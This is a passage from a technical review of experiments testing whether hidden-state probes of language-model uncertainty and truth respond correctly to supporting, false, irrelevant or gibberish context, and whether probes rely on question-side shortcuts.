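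The experiment had no control context either. In this respect it was weaker than the hint experiment two years earlier, which compared good hints with wrong and irrelevant ones.

The result is also hard to interpret because Kossen and colleagues used the hidden state at the last token of the model's answer. That answer was usually a wrong guess without a passage and usually right with one, when the model may have copied it from the passage. The hidden state at the end of a copied answer could differ from the one at the end of a guess in many ways, and the probe's output might depend on any of them. Copying coincided with low entropy in this test, but it doesn't always. If a passage mentions several plausible names and the model copies a different one in each sample, entropy stays high, but a probe that detects copying would still predict low uncertainty.

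Kossen and colleagues also trained probes on the last token of the question, which would avoid this problem, but they report the context test only for probes applied after the answer.

Even if the probe's output matched semantic entropy perfectly, the probe might be measuring something else. The passages raised accuracy and lowered entropy at the same time, so the output of a probe that detects wrong answers would also have fallen. Showing that the probe captures semantic entropy in particular would require passages that change either accuracy or entropy but not both.

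All of this evidence comes from one model and one dataset. The result is encouraging and rules out the simplest alternative explanation, but it does not establish that the probe tracks which questions the model can answer.

### Newer models and supporting passages

Nobody seems to have published a replication of either experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, although one inside a longer paper would be easy to miss. Several recent studies cover parts of the design.

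In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of six models on TriviaQA with and without a supporting document. With the document, accuracy rose from 61% to 85% for Llama 2 7B, from 56% to 86% for Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 75% to 91% for Gemma 2 9B. The document may have corrected Gemma's answers on as few as 16% of the questions, so repeating the experiment on a stronger model would require harder questions than TriviaQA's, or many more questions. They also trained classifiers to predict correctness from the models' internals, but only on questions without a document.

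Liu and colleagues' 61% for Llama 2 7B without a document is far above the 26% that Kossen and colleagues found, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Liu and colleagues used the chat version, filtered the questions and had another language model judge the answers, whereas Kossen and colleagues scored short answers by their word overlap with the reference. If strict scoring accounts for part of the gap, some of the rise from 26% to 78% may have come from answers that were already correct but only matched the reference wording once the model could copy it from the passage.

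The fall in uncertainty seems to carry over to newer models. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, sampled 15 answers per question from Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Fanar 1 9B, an Arabic-centred model. They selected questions that a model got right less than 40% of the time without a passage and more than 60% of the time with a correct one. On these questions, an uncertainty measure computed from the model's next-token scores fell when they added the passage, most clearly for Qwen and Gemma. Because they selected questions where the passage had helped, the result doesn't show what happens when a passage fails to help. They also trained probes, but tested them on questions without passages.

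Such failures are common even in larger models. Yeh and Li gave the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B relevant documents for trivia questions that it could not answer alone. It then got 65.2% right and 27.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. They also found that adding relevant documents changed the hidden state at the last token of the prompt fairly little. This could make the context test harder to pass for a probe that reads that position, although a small overall shift can still be large along the probe's direction.

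Another approach is to train the probe on prompts that already contain retrieved text. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes trained on semantic entropy labels for a model that searches the web. Both the labels and the hidden states are collected after the model receives the search results. Such probes may well suit search systems better, but training them this way doesn't test whether a probe trained on questions alone still works when a document is added to the prompt.

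### Clues that arrive one at a time

The closest recent work to the hint experiment is by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*. They gave models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families a series of clues and recorded each model's confidence after every clue. None of their methods for measuring confidence was a trained probe on hidden states. One method, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "true" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether it is true or false. Another, self-consistency, is the share of sampled answers that agree with the given one.

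To check whether confidence rises with the clues, they compare every pair of turns in a conversation:

τ = (pairs where the later turn has higher confidence − pairs where it has lower confidence) / all pairs

If confidence goes 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 over four turns, it rises in five of the six pairs of turns and falls in one, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. τ is 1 if confidence rises at every turn and 0 if there is no overall trend.

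On GRACE, a set of quiz questions with increasingly specific clues, Llama 3.1 8B had an average τ of 0.48 with P(True) and 0.52 with self-consistency, so the two methods are about equally good by direction of change. But the average gap between confidence and accuracy at matching stages of the conversations was 0.50 for P(True) and 0.11 for self-consistency. An estimate can change in the right direction when the model gets helpful information and still be far from the true chance of a right answer. The same could be true of P(IK) in the hint experiment and of the semantic entropy probe, since neither test checked the size of the change against a calibrated standard.

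### A frozen probe after the user supplies the answer

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, comes closest to repeating the test with a frozen probe. The models are mostly from 2024, and the answer comes from the user instead of a passage. A model first answers a short question. Tran trains a linear correctness probe on the hidden states of these first answers, averaged over each answer's tokens, and then freezes it. In the next turn, the user corrects the model by stating the right answer, asks it to answer again, or agrees with it. The last two are controls, because they lengthen the conversation without supplying a new answer.

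The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 7B on 200 TriviaQA questions. The model got 81 of them wrong at first. The probe predicts correctness, so a rise in its score means more confidence.

| User's second message | Wrong answers that became right | Probe change, all questions | Probe change, answers still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the right answer | 65 | +0.17 | +0.27 |
| Asks again | 0 | +0.15 | +0.38 |
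| Agrees with the model | 2 | +0.15 | +0.38 |

The probe rose by 0.64 on the 65 corrected answers, as it should. But its average rise over all questions was almost as large when the user just asked again, even though no wrong answers became right. The first row alone therefore doesn't show that the probe passed the test.

Some of this rise is an artefact of training. The probe had been trained on the first answers to these same questions and separated right from wrong perfectly, so the wrong answers' scores started near zero and had little room to fall. Tran refitted the probe so that it was never trained on the questions it scored, then repeated the measurement on answers that stayed wrong. After the user asked again, the score still rose by 0.32 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.20 for Llama 3 8B. It rose by 0.07 for Qwen2 7B, with a margin of error that included zero, and fell for Mistral 7B, Phi-4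 and Qwen 2.5 14B. So the effect is real for one model, has support from a second, and doesn't generalise to the other four. Tran describes most of the study as exploratory.

For Qwen 2.5 7B, Tran concludes that the probe tracks whether the model keeps its answer rather than whether the answer is true. Copying is another possible explanation. When the user asks again, the conversation already contains the model's earlier answer, and when the user corrects the model, it already contains the right answer. The output of a probe that reacted to repeated text would rise in both cases. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Among answers that were still wrong after the user asked again, the probe's output rose by 0.40 for the 67 that were repeated word for word, but it also rose by 0.32 for the 14 that changed. Some of those 14 may have been rewordings. The semantic entropy probe of Kossen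 and colleagues also read the hidden state after an answer that the model could have copied, so copying might explain its results too.

For a probe of semantic entropy, higher confidence in a repeated wrong answer might be correct, because the model may have become more consistent. Tran did not measure semantic entropy, but compared the probe with the probability that the model assigned to its answer. Both rose on average when the user asked again. But among the answers that stayed wrong, the two changes were weakly related, with rank correlations between −0.09 and 0.27 (1 would mean that they put the answers in the same order). Two measures can therefore both rise on average without rising most for the same answers.

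## Experiments with irrelevant, false and missing context

In Tran's experiment, a probe's output rose after a message that supplied no answer. Other researchers have varied the context more widely, using gibberish, unrelated sentences, false passages and off-topic documents. Hardly any of them ran an uncertainty probe on these prompts, but some tested closely related methods, and others measured how the model's own uncertainty changes, which a probe would have to track.

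### The premise effect

The most systematic controls come from research on whether hidden states carry a signal of truth. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to estimate the probability that a statement is true. These probes have much in common with correctness probes that read the end of an answer, because both have to separate hidden states that follow true statements from those that follow false ones. Researchers usually train both kinds on text without supporting context, and both should respond to an added sentence that establishes whether the statement is true.

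Each prompt contains a statement to judge, called the hypothesis, usually with premises before it. In one example, the question is whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter. The hypothesis is that "June" is the right answer. The prompt ends by labelling this answer either "correct" or "incorrect", and the probe reads the hidden state at that last word. Schouten and colleagues run both versions and combine the two outputs into one probability that the hypothesis is true.

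Write p(h) for this probability when the hypothesis stands alone, and p(h; q) when premise q comes before it. The premise effect is the difference:

PE = p(h; q) − p(h)

It should be positive if the premise supports the hypothesis and negative if the premise contradicts it. Schouten and colleagues then replace the premise with something else and compare the result with PE. This gives four error scores:

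E1 = |p(h; random characters) − p(h)| / |PE|

E2 = |p(h; unrelated premise) − p(h)| / |PE|

E3 = max{(p(h; negated premise) − p(h)) / PE, 0}

E4 = |p(h; negated premise) − p(h; q)| / |PE|

Suppose the probe gives a hypothesis 0.50 on its own and 0.80 after a supporting premise, so PE is 0.30. If gibberish moves the output to 0.35, E1 is 0.15/0.30, or 0.5. If an unrelated premise moves it to 0.62, E2 is 0.12/0.30, or 0.4. E1 and E2 should both be close to zero, because neither text affects whether the hypothesis is true.

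The other two scores concern a premise that the prompt labels "incorrect". A model could defensibly treat such a premise in two ways. If it accepts the label, a supporting premise should no longer raise the probability, and E3 should be zero. If it ignores the label and relies on its own assessment of the premise, affirming and denying the premise should have the same effect, and E4 should be zero. If the negated premise gives 0.59 in the example above, E3 is 0.3 and E4 is 0.7. The two scores always add up to at least 1. A total above 1 is not necessarily a fault, because denying a supporting premise may reasonably push the probability below its starting point. But if E3 is above 1 because denying the premise moved the output further in the premise's direction than affirming it did, the result makes sense under neither policy.

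### Gibberish in place of a premise

Schouten and colleagues made the gibberish by replacing the letters of each premise with random ones, keeping the word lengths. "Fog is made of water droplets" became "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk". The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B on EntailmentBank, the dataset of school science questions that the daylight example comes from. Each probe uses logistic regression, the standard linear form, at the layer where it was most accurate. The last column uses the model's own probabilities for the words "correct" and "incorrect".

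| | Probe trained without premises | Probe trained with premises | Model's own output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After premises that support it | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| After premises that contradict it | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| E1 (random characters) | 1.04 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| E2 (unrelated premises) | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| E3 (negation, prompt taken at its word) | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
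| E4 (negation ignored) | 1.36 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

The first probe passes the kind of test that Kossen and colleagues ran, because its output moved a long way in the right direction when premises appeared, even though its training data had none. But its E1 was 1.04, which means that random characters typically moved the output about as far as the real premises did. Its E2 of 0.90 is nearly as bad. A probe based on the difference between the average hidden states for true and false statements, also trained without premises, did better, with an E1 of 0.68 and an E2 of 0.79.

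E2 penalizes the probes a little unfairly, because the unrelated premises in EntailmentBank are often on the same topic as the question. For a question about the main function of a tree's trunk, one of them states that bark protects the trunk. The score for random characters doesn't have this problem. But both scores can be high simply because the real premise had little effect. Many of the premises are facts that the model may already know, and when PE is close to zero, even a small response to random characters gives a large ratio. Schouten and colleagues report trimmed averages, which leave out the most extreme values, but this only partly solves the problem.

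Training with premises halved E1, from 1.04 to 0.52. Some of this improvement comes from the denominator, the average effect of supporting premises, which grew from 0.28 to 0.42. That alone would have lowered E1 to roughly 0.7. So the probe seems to have become somewhat less sensitive to gibberish and considerably more sensitive to supporting premises. Its training data contained only relevant premises, all labelled "correct", so it had no examples of premises it should ignore.

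The last column of the table gives an E1 of 0.96 for the model's own output, so gibberish also changed how the model would have completed the sentence. A probe that tracked the model's behavior perfectly would therefore have scored badly too. To tell whether an error score near 1 comes from the probe or the model, a researcher has to measure the model's behavior under the control context.

### Why averages can hide this

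All of these scores except E3 use absolute changes, so increases and decreases count equally instead of cancelling out. If gibberish raises the output for one hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.7 and lowers it for another from 0.5 to 0.3, the average shift is zero but the average absolute shift is 0.2. A researcher who compared only the average outputs would conclude that the control had no effect.

An E1 near 1 suggests that a change in the probe's output on any single question is weak evidence about that question. A system that uses a probe to decide whether to trust a particular answer relies on such evidence. However, an E1 near 1 does not mean that gibberish would have produced the large average drop that Kossen and colleagues saw when they added supporting passages, because the effects of gibberish might have gone in both directions.

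Schouten and colleagues also used SNLI, a dataset in which the premise and the hypothesis both describe a picture that the model can't see. The probe trained without premises gave supported hypotheses an average of 0.67 after a description labelled "correct", and 0.71 after the same description labelled "incorrect". Without the picture, the model had little basis for rejecting the label, so the probe's output probably depended mostly on what the description contained, regardless of its label. The model's own output also differed little between the two labels, at 0.57 for "correct" and 0.58 for "incorrect".

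Larger size did not reliably help, since Llama 2 13B did not score consistently lower than the 7B model. In OLMo 7B, instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made the probe's output in the later layers depend much more on whether the prompt affirmed or denied the premise.

### Taking the premises away

Another way to test a probe is to measure how well it performs without the information it supposedly uses, rather than how far its output moves. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3 0.6B, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as a negation. The model answered "yes" every time, but a linear probe on its hidden states separated the valid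 conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.962 when tested on logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

They then repeated the measurement with the premises removed, and again with premises from another example. Neither prompt contains the information needed to tell whether the conclusion follows from the original premises, so a probe that detected only logical validity should have an AUROC of about 0.5. The AUROC was 0.817 without premises and 0.828 with premises from another example.

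The probe therefore kept more than two thirds of its advantage over guessing without the premises, seemingly because an edited sentence often sounds less plausible than the original. For negated conclusions, the AUROC was 0.933 without premises. The borrowed premises are a useful control because they keep the format of the prompt but supply the wrong content. They added almost nothing to the score, so the rise from 0.828 to 0.962 must come mainly from having the right premises.

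Some of the invalid conclusions swapped who does what to whom, so the probe could not use plausibility as a shortcut. In an invented example, "the clerk audits the manager" becomes "the manager audits the clerk", which uses the same words and sounds about equally plausible. On these role swaps, the AUROC fell to 0.592 without premises but was 0.915 with them. There were only 46 role swaps, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the large gap shows that the hidden states carry a signal that depends on the premises. The same probe can therefore have access to this signal and still rely heavily on plausibility where that shortcut exists.

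A second task removed the shortcut altogether. The prompt describes an ant's moves on a grid, and the candidate conclusion gives its final position. Each false position is the true endpoint of another path with a similar number of moves, so the position alone doesn't show whether the conclusion is true, and a probe without the moves scored exactly 0.500. With the moves, the probe scored 0.704 on paths of two or three steps and 0.581 on paths of four to six. These scores are far below 0.962, but the difference can't all be attributed to the lost shortcut, because the model is also bad at this task.

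For an uncertainty probe, the equivalent control would be to replace every supporting passage with one from another question, keep the labels from the original prompts, and compute AUROC. The remaining score could not depend on the information in the passages. This control complements measuring the average shift in the probe's outputs, because if adding a passage lowered every output by the same large amount, the average shift would be large but AUROC would not change.

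### Hints that add no knowledge

A model's uncertainty can also fall when the added text consists only of the model's own output. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) used this effect in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* to build the In-Context Learning Test, which is meant to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty about the next token. Uncertainty is epistemic when the model lacks a fact, as when it is unsure how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has one right continuation. It is aleatoric when many continuations are acceptable, as after "Vänern is".

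The test uses only the model's output probabilities, and it works as follows.

1. Give the model a prompt and list its most probable next tokens.
2. For each of these candidates, build a longer prompt that contains the original prompt, the candidate, a marker for the start of a new document, and the original prompt again.
3. Run the model on each longer prompt and compute the entropy of its prediction for the next token.
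4. Take the lowest of these entropies. A low value counts as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

The idea is that a model that lacks a fact will copy the answer it has just seen, whereas one example will not sway a model that has learned that there are many good continuations. Ahdritz and colleagues first checked that this was possible in an artificial setting. They trained a small model on made-up questions, each marked as having either a fixed answer or one that changed at random each time. When a hint came before a fixed-answer question, the model's prediction moved towards the hint, whether or not the hint was right. Hints did not affect its predictions on the random questions.

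For real text, they used a larger model to supply the labels. If the small model was uncertain about a token and the larger one was nearly sure, they labeled the uncertainty epistemic. If the larger model was about as uncertain as the small one, they labeled it aleatoric. They then varied the added text to see which parts mattered.

| Text before the repeated prompt | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original method | 0.68 |
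| Each candidate continued to the end of its sentence | 0.70 |
| Irrelevant text inserted after the hint | 0.64 |
| Only the most probable candidate used | 0.65 |
| Random tokens used as hints | 0.61 |
| No marker between the hint and the repeated prompt | 0.56 |

Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the method is not very sensitive to the information in the context. It kept more than half of its advantage over guessing when the hints were random tokens. Removing the marker between documents hurt performance more than any change to the content. The method also failed on another family of models, Pythia, which tended to repeat the context whatever the prompt was.

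These tests used tokens where the small model's entropy was at least 2 bits, the entropy of four equally likely options, so most of the hints must have been wrong. They could still make the model more certain. A fall in uncertainty after a passage is added may therefore show only that the model had something to copy. If the passage is true, copying from it does let the model answer the prompt, and a probe of that ability should respond. But the fall alone doesn't show that the model has distinguished an informative passage from an uninformative one.

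The experiment has limits as evidence on this point. The "irrelevant" condition left the hint in place, so it tested distraction rather than the removal of useful content. The AUROC values measure how well the method sorted the tokens, not how far entropy fell under each kind of hint. The experiment also did not use a probe, although a probe that predicts output entropy well would respond to hints in the same way as the entropy itself.

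### False passages

If models copy hints, a false passage should make them give wrong answers confidently. Zhou and colleagues tested this as well as the supporting passages described earlier. They took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and had GPT-4.1 mini write plausible passages that pointed to a wrong answer. In one example, the question was who the president of the United States is. Without context, Qwen 2.5 7B answered "Joe Biden", which was out of date. When the prompt included a false statement that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the model answered "Oliver Trump" and gave its answer higher scores than before.

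After the false passage, the share of correct answers fell to nearly zero on many questions across the datasets. Zhou and colleagues then looked at questions that a model had mostly answered correctly on its own and mostly got wrong after the passage. On these questions, uncertainty scores became less spread out and shifted lower in all three models, most of all in Gemma 3 12B, even though the conflict between the passage and what the model knows might be expected to raise uncertainty.

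Their measure of uncertainty needs some care. At each token, it takes the K highest raw scores (logits) that the model gives to possible next tokens, calls them a₁ to a_K, and computes

epistemic uncertainty = K / ((a₁ + 1) + … + (a_K + 1))

High scores give low uncertainty, whether or not one token scores well above the rest. With K = 2, scores of 30 and 10 give an uncertainty of 2/42, or about 0.048. Scores of 30 and 30 give 2/62, or about 0.032, even though neither token is favored. A low value on this measure therefore doesn't guarantee that repeated samples would agree.

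The instructions also changed. Without a passage, they were only to answer concisely. With one, they were to use only the facts in the sources, cite them, and say so if they were insufficient, so a model that repeated the false answer was following instructions. The citation may also have lowered the measured uncertainty, because Zhou and colleagues averaged over the most certain tokens in each response, which could easily include the citation. The evidence that false passages produce wrong answers is solid, but the evidence that they also raise confidence is weaker, although it fits what Ahdritz and colleagues found with hints.

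### When low uncertainty is the right reading

When a model is confident but wrong, a low uncertainty score is a failure for a correctness probe but may be accurate for a semantic entropy probe. Correctness and semantic entropy don't always move in opposite directions, though. In this invented example, a model answers a question ten times, with and without a false passage.

| Condition | Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy | Error rate |
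|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 9 right, 1 wrong | 0.33 | 10% |
| Model follows the passage half the time | 5 right, 5 with the passage's answer | 0.69 | 50% |
| Model always follows the passage | 10 with the passage's answer | 0 | 100% |

The error rate rises throughout, but semantic entropy rises and then falls to zero. In the middle row, good probes of both kinds should give higher uncertainty than they did without the passage. Their outputs should differ only in the last row. A researcher who adds false passages therefore needs to sample answers to each question before deciding how a probe should have responded.

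What we can expect of a correctness probe depends on whether the model could answer the question without the passage. If it could, its hidden states might still contain some information about the right answer or about the conflict with the passage, and a good probe might detect it. If it couldn't, and the passage is plausible, the hidden states may contain nothing to indicate that the passage is false. Zhou and colleagues selected questions that the model could answer without the passage, which makes them a fair test for a correctness probe. However, they ran their own probes only on questions without passages.

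### Documents that miss the point

Irrelevant documents often change the model's behavior, which complicates using them as a control context that lengthens the prompt without supplying the answer. Yeh and Li included what they call distracting documents in their experiments, using GPT-5 to pick them out from real search results. These documents closely resemble the question in meaning but don't support the right answer.

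When given a distracting document, one on the right topic but without the answer, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B correctly answered only 8.5% of the trivia questions it could answer on its own. It answered 29.7% incorrectly and declined to answer 61.8%. With the same kind of document, the base model still correctly answered 79.5% of the questions it could answer on its own and declined only 4.7%. A control should leave a model's ability to answer intact, so these documents are a poor control for the instruction-tuned model, although they would ordinarily be the best-matched one because they share the question's vocabulary.

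Refusals cause a particular problem for semantic entropy. If the model says in all ten samples that it doesn't know, but words it differently each time, a grouping step that treats these answers as equivalent will give an entropy of zero. An irrelevant document could then lower the reference uncertainty as much as a supporting one does. A semantic entropy probe whose prediction also fell would be accurate, but a researcher who expected no change would count this as a failure. If the correctness labels count refusals as wrong answers, the same document would instead raise the error rate to close to 100%.

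In these results, the size of a change in the hidden state is also a poor indicator of confidence. Relevant documents changed the hidden state fairly little, but on questions that the models could already answer, the models usually gave their responses a significantly higher likelihood with a relevant document than without one. In the base models, even random documents changed the hidden state little. The large changes in the instruction-tuned models therefore seem to reflect the decision not to answer more than the presence of extra text.

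The layer a probe reads could also matter. Yeh and Li found that later layers increasingly emphasised knowledge from training, which limited the influence of the documents. They also found that one relevant document among several irrelevant ones could anchor the hidden state and suppress the effect of the rest. An irrelevant document may therefore have a large effect alone and a small one next to a supporting document, so a researcher cannot measure the effect of added length in one setting and subtract it in the other.

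### Measuring doubt as a set of answers

The benchmark *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these difficulties by turning open questions into multiple-choice ones, so the model can't refuse and its uncertainty is spread over a few fixed options. It covers eight methods for combining a language model with a search system, and eight datasets in five domains, including healthcare and programming.

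Its measure of uncertainty comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of answers instead of one. In the simpler of the two versions that Nguyen and colleagues use, each option gets a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigns to it. The researchers collect the scores of the right answers on a set of calibration questions. If there are 99 such questions and the set should include the right answer 90% of the time, they use the 90th smallest score as the threshold. For a new question, the set contains every option that scores at or below the threshold. The 90% guarantee holds as long as new questions are like the calibration questions.

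If the threshold is 0.8, an option needs a probability of at least 0.2 to be in the set. If the model gives four options probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, the set has two members. If an irrelevant document flattens these to 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10, the set grows to three, which means more uncertainty.

Confident errors on the calibration questions can increase set size but don't affect entropy. Suppose the model gives the right option a probability of only 0.01 on ten of the 99 calibration questions. The threshold then rises to at least 0.99, and every option with a probability of 0.01 or more gets into the set. Sets become large even for questions where the model's probabilities look decisive. Nguyen and colleagues give a related reason for preferring the method. Entropy stays the same if the probabilities switch places among the options, although the answer may go from right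 to wrong. Set size therefore depends on the model's accuracy on the calibration questions as well as the spread of its probabilities on the question at hand, so it would be a poor reference for a probe that is supposed to track semantic entropy.

Nguyen and colleagues found that when retrieval improved accuracy, uncertainty often fell too. This relationship did not hold when the documents were irrelevant, especially when the model had little relevant knowledge of its own. They also found that retrieving more documents could amplify confident errors. A control document in a context test may therefore have different effects on questions the model can already answer and questions it can't, so the test needs separate results for each group. An average over both could make a probe look stable even if its output rose in one group and fell in the other.

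## Evidence that probes read features of the question

The high scores that Kossen and colleagues got on BioASQ in the early layers of Llama 2 7B are suspicious, because recalling a fact seems to take most of a model's layers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research that found three steps in this process. Early layers gather stored information about the question's subject, middle layers carry it to the last token, and upper layers pick out the requested attribute. In the early layers, then, the last token has received little of this information, but it may already carry traces of the question's form.

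Kossen and colleagues suspect that the probes recognised yes-no questions. A yes-no question allows only two meanings, so the semantic entropy of ten sampled answers can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, whereas for an open question it can reach 2.30. If the threshold between "low" and "high" is above 0.69, every yes-no question gets the label "low", even if the model doesn't know the answer.

Kossen and colleagues add that this works best for a model with low accuracy. To see why, suppose 40 of 100 questions are yes-no questions, and a weak model has high entropy on 50 of the 60 open ones. A probe that detects only the question type then has an AUROC of 0.90. If a stronger model has high entropy on only 20 of the open questions, the same probe gets 0.75, because 40 of the open questions now have low entropy too.

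One could check whether this explains the scores by computing AUROC separately for yes-no questions and for the rest.

### A rule that ignores the model

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) gives this kind of breakdown for RAGTruth, a dataset in which human annotators marked hallucinations in responses to three tasks: writing a text from structured data, answering questions and summarising. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B. ReDeEP is a detector that combines measures of how much the model copies from the supplied document and how much it draws on its stored knowledge.

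| Task | Responses with hallucinations | AUROC of ReDeEP | AUROC of a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from data | 86% | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Answering questions | 52% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Summarising | 46% | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| All three together | | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Both methods score higher on the three tasks together than on any one of them, so much of the 0.73 and the 0.80 must come from telling the tasks apart. A good detector should rate responses written from data as riskier, because they are more likely to contain hallucinations. But Dubanowska and colleagues tested a rule that uses only the task, predicting a hallucination if the model is writing from data and none otherwise. Its AUROC was 0.712, compared with 0.714 on the same data for a semantic entropy probe and 0.704 for SAPLMA, a classifier that uses hidden states to predict whether a statement is true.

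The semantic entropy probe could have relied on the type of task, though the near tie does not prove that it did. A linear probe on the model's last layer perfectly identified the prompts for writing from data, which contain JSON, a format for structured data.

### Negated sentences

According to Dubanowska and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann had already run a simpler test of SAPLMA, on negated sentences, and found that its accuracy fell to chance. They suggested that SAPLMA might be detecting a property such as "true and contains no negation". In training data without negations, that property is the same as truth. But a classifier that detects it would label "Paris is not in Spain" false, even though the sentence is true. If half the negated sentences are true, labeling them all false gives 50% accuracy.

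Levinstein and Herrmann also examined Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that looks for a truth direction without labels. It requires, among other things, that a statement and its negation get opposite values. However, a probe that outputs 1 for every sentence containing "not" and 0 for every other sentence meets this requirement, and the method did find probes that detected negation.

A probe that fails a negation test doesn't measure truth in general. The hidden states may still contain a truth signal, though, because a probe trained without negated statements has no examples from which to learn how to handle them. In later work, Dubanowska and colleagues recommend testing any supposed truth signal against negation and de Morgan's rules, which say, for example, that denying "A or B" means denying both, and Schouten and colleagues use premise-negation scores to apply a similar test to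 the text before a statement.

Negation works well for testing truth probes because adding one word reverses the right answer. No single word reliably changes whether a model can answer a question, so researchers studying uncertainty probes more often test how accurately they can make the same predictions without the hidden states.

### How much the text gives away

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* makes a measure out of this comparison. It divides the information in a hidden state into a question side, which is the same for every model, and a model side, such as whether this particular model has the fact. The Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE, is the score that a predictor can get from the question side. Subtracting it leaves an estimate of what the model side adds:

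model-side contribution ≈ score with both sides − AQE

The paper describes three ways in which a question can help a probe predict whether the model's answer will be labeled correct. First, the model's accuracy may vary by subject. For Llama 3 8B on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the share of right answers was close to 0 or 1 in many subject areas, so knowing the area was nearly enough to predict the label. Second, the question's format affects accuracy, because a model that guesses on a two-option question is right half the time. Third, the answer key may be incomplete. If the key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, and a probe can learn which subjects have incomplete keys.

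The SelfAware dataset contains answerable questions and unanswerable ones, such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" Its labels depend only on the question and are the same for every model, regardless of what the model knows, so a probe could score perfectly on SelfAware without detecting anything about the model.

The paper concludes that existing detection methods rely heavily on question-side shortcuts. If a probe scores 0.80 and a predictor using only the question side scores 0.70, the remaining 0.10 is what the model side adds once the question side is known. But this subtraction attributes to the question all the information that belongs to both sides. For example, a model that is good at science will tend to know the answer to any given science question. A weak question-only predictor also misses regularities that the probe may be using, which makes the model-side contribution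 look too large.

Some baselines are weak because they use only one token of the input. Ahdritz and colleagues replace the hidden state with the vector that enters the first layer. At that point, a token's vector contains no information from the other tokens, so a classifier that reads it at one position can succeed only if that one token predicts the label. This is a useful check for their task, because next-token predictions are often uncertain after a full stop. But it would not have caught the problem with BioASQ, where the word that marks a yes-no question usually comes at the start and the last token is often just a question mark. A classifier that reads the whole question is a much stronger baseline.

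### Holding the model's own entropy fixed

A probe can also score well by reading something already evident in the model's output. Ahdritz and colleagues faced this problem when they trained linear probes on a small model to distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty about the next token, using labels from a larger model. The two models' entropies are strongly correlated, so a probe could predict the labels fairly well by estimating the small model's entropy.

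Ahdritz and colleagues therefore trained separate probes for narrow bands of the small model's entropy. In the band from 2 to 3 bits, for example, the small model is about equally unsure on every token. The probe has to distinguish tokens on which the larger model's entropy is near zero from those on which it is also between 2 and 3 bits. The researchers also balanced the two groups by the preceding token, so that the probe could not predict the label just from a preceding full stop or similar token.

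For LLaMA 7B with labels from LLaMA 30B, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.94 on Wikipedia articles. The best threshold on the small model's entropy reached only 0.54, which confirms that the band had removed nearly all of that shortcut. Without retraining, the probe scored 0.82 on computer code, 0.79 on multilingual parliamentary proceedings and 0.88 on posts from question-and-answer forums. For the Pythia models, the probe's AUROC dropped from 0.87 on Wikipedia to 0.67 on code.

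These figures somewhat overstate the probe's accuracy, because the test left out every token on which the larger model's confidence was moderate. With those tokens included, accuracy for one pair of models fell from the high 80s to about 75%.

The controls also leave one kind of shortcut open. Ahdritz and colleagues observe that the tokens only the larger model predicts confidently tend to be dates, people and technical terms. A probe that detected from the sentence that a date or a name was due would do well without any information about what the small model has learned. The researchers acknowledge that their controls can't rule out cues from particular word sequences, so they ran the tests on other kinds of text. The result for code is the most reassuring because code looks very different from an encyclopedia. Detecting that a date is due may be legitimate for their purpose, which is to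 find out whether the next token is knowable, but it would be a shortcut for a probe that is supposed to show whether the model has learned that particular date.

### Physics problems with an irrelevant detail

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, compared a probe with more baselines than most studies do. They wrote 155 families of physics problems, each with four versions that differ only in a detail, and used a computer algebra system to prove for every family that the detail can't change the answer. In one family, the task is to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s across a laboratory whose floor area is 10, 20, 40 or 80 m².

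Qwen 2.5 7B gave the right answer, 36 J, in all four versions, but the log-probability of that answer fell by 1.03 nats between the smallest floor and the largest, so its probability fell by a factor of 2.8. Mishra and colleagues call a family sensitive if the largest such drop is at least 0.5 nats. By this definition, Qwen was sensitive on 70 of the 140 families they labelled, and Llama 3.1 8B on 32. The largest effects came from irrelevant numbers close to the right answer. For example, adding a second torque of 6.9 N·m to a problem whose answer was 6.928 lowered the log-probability by 10 nats.

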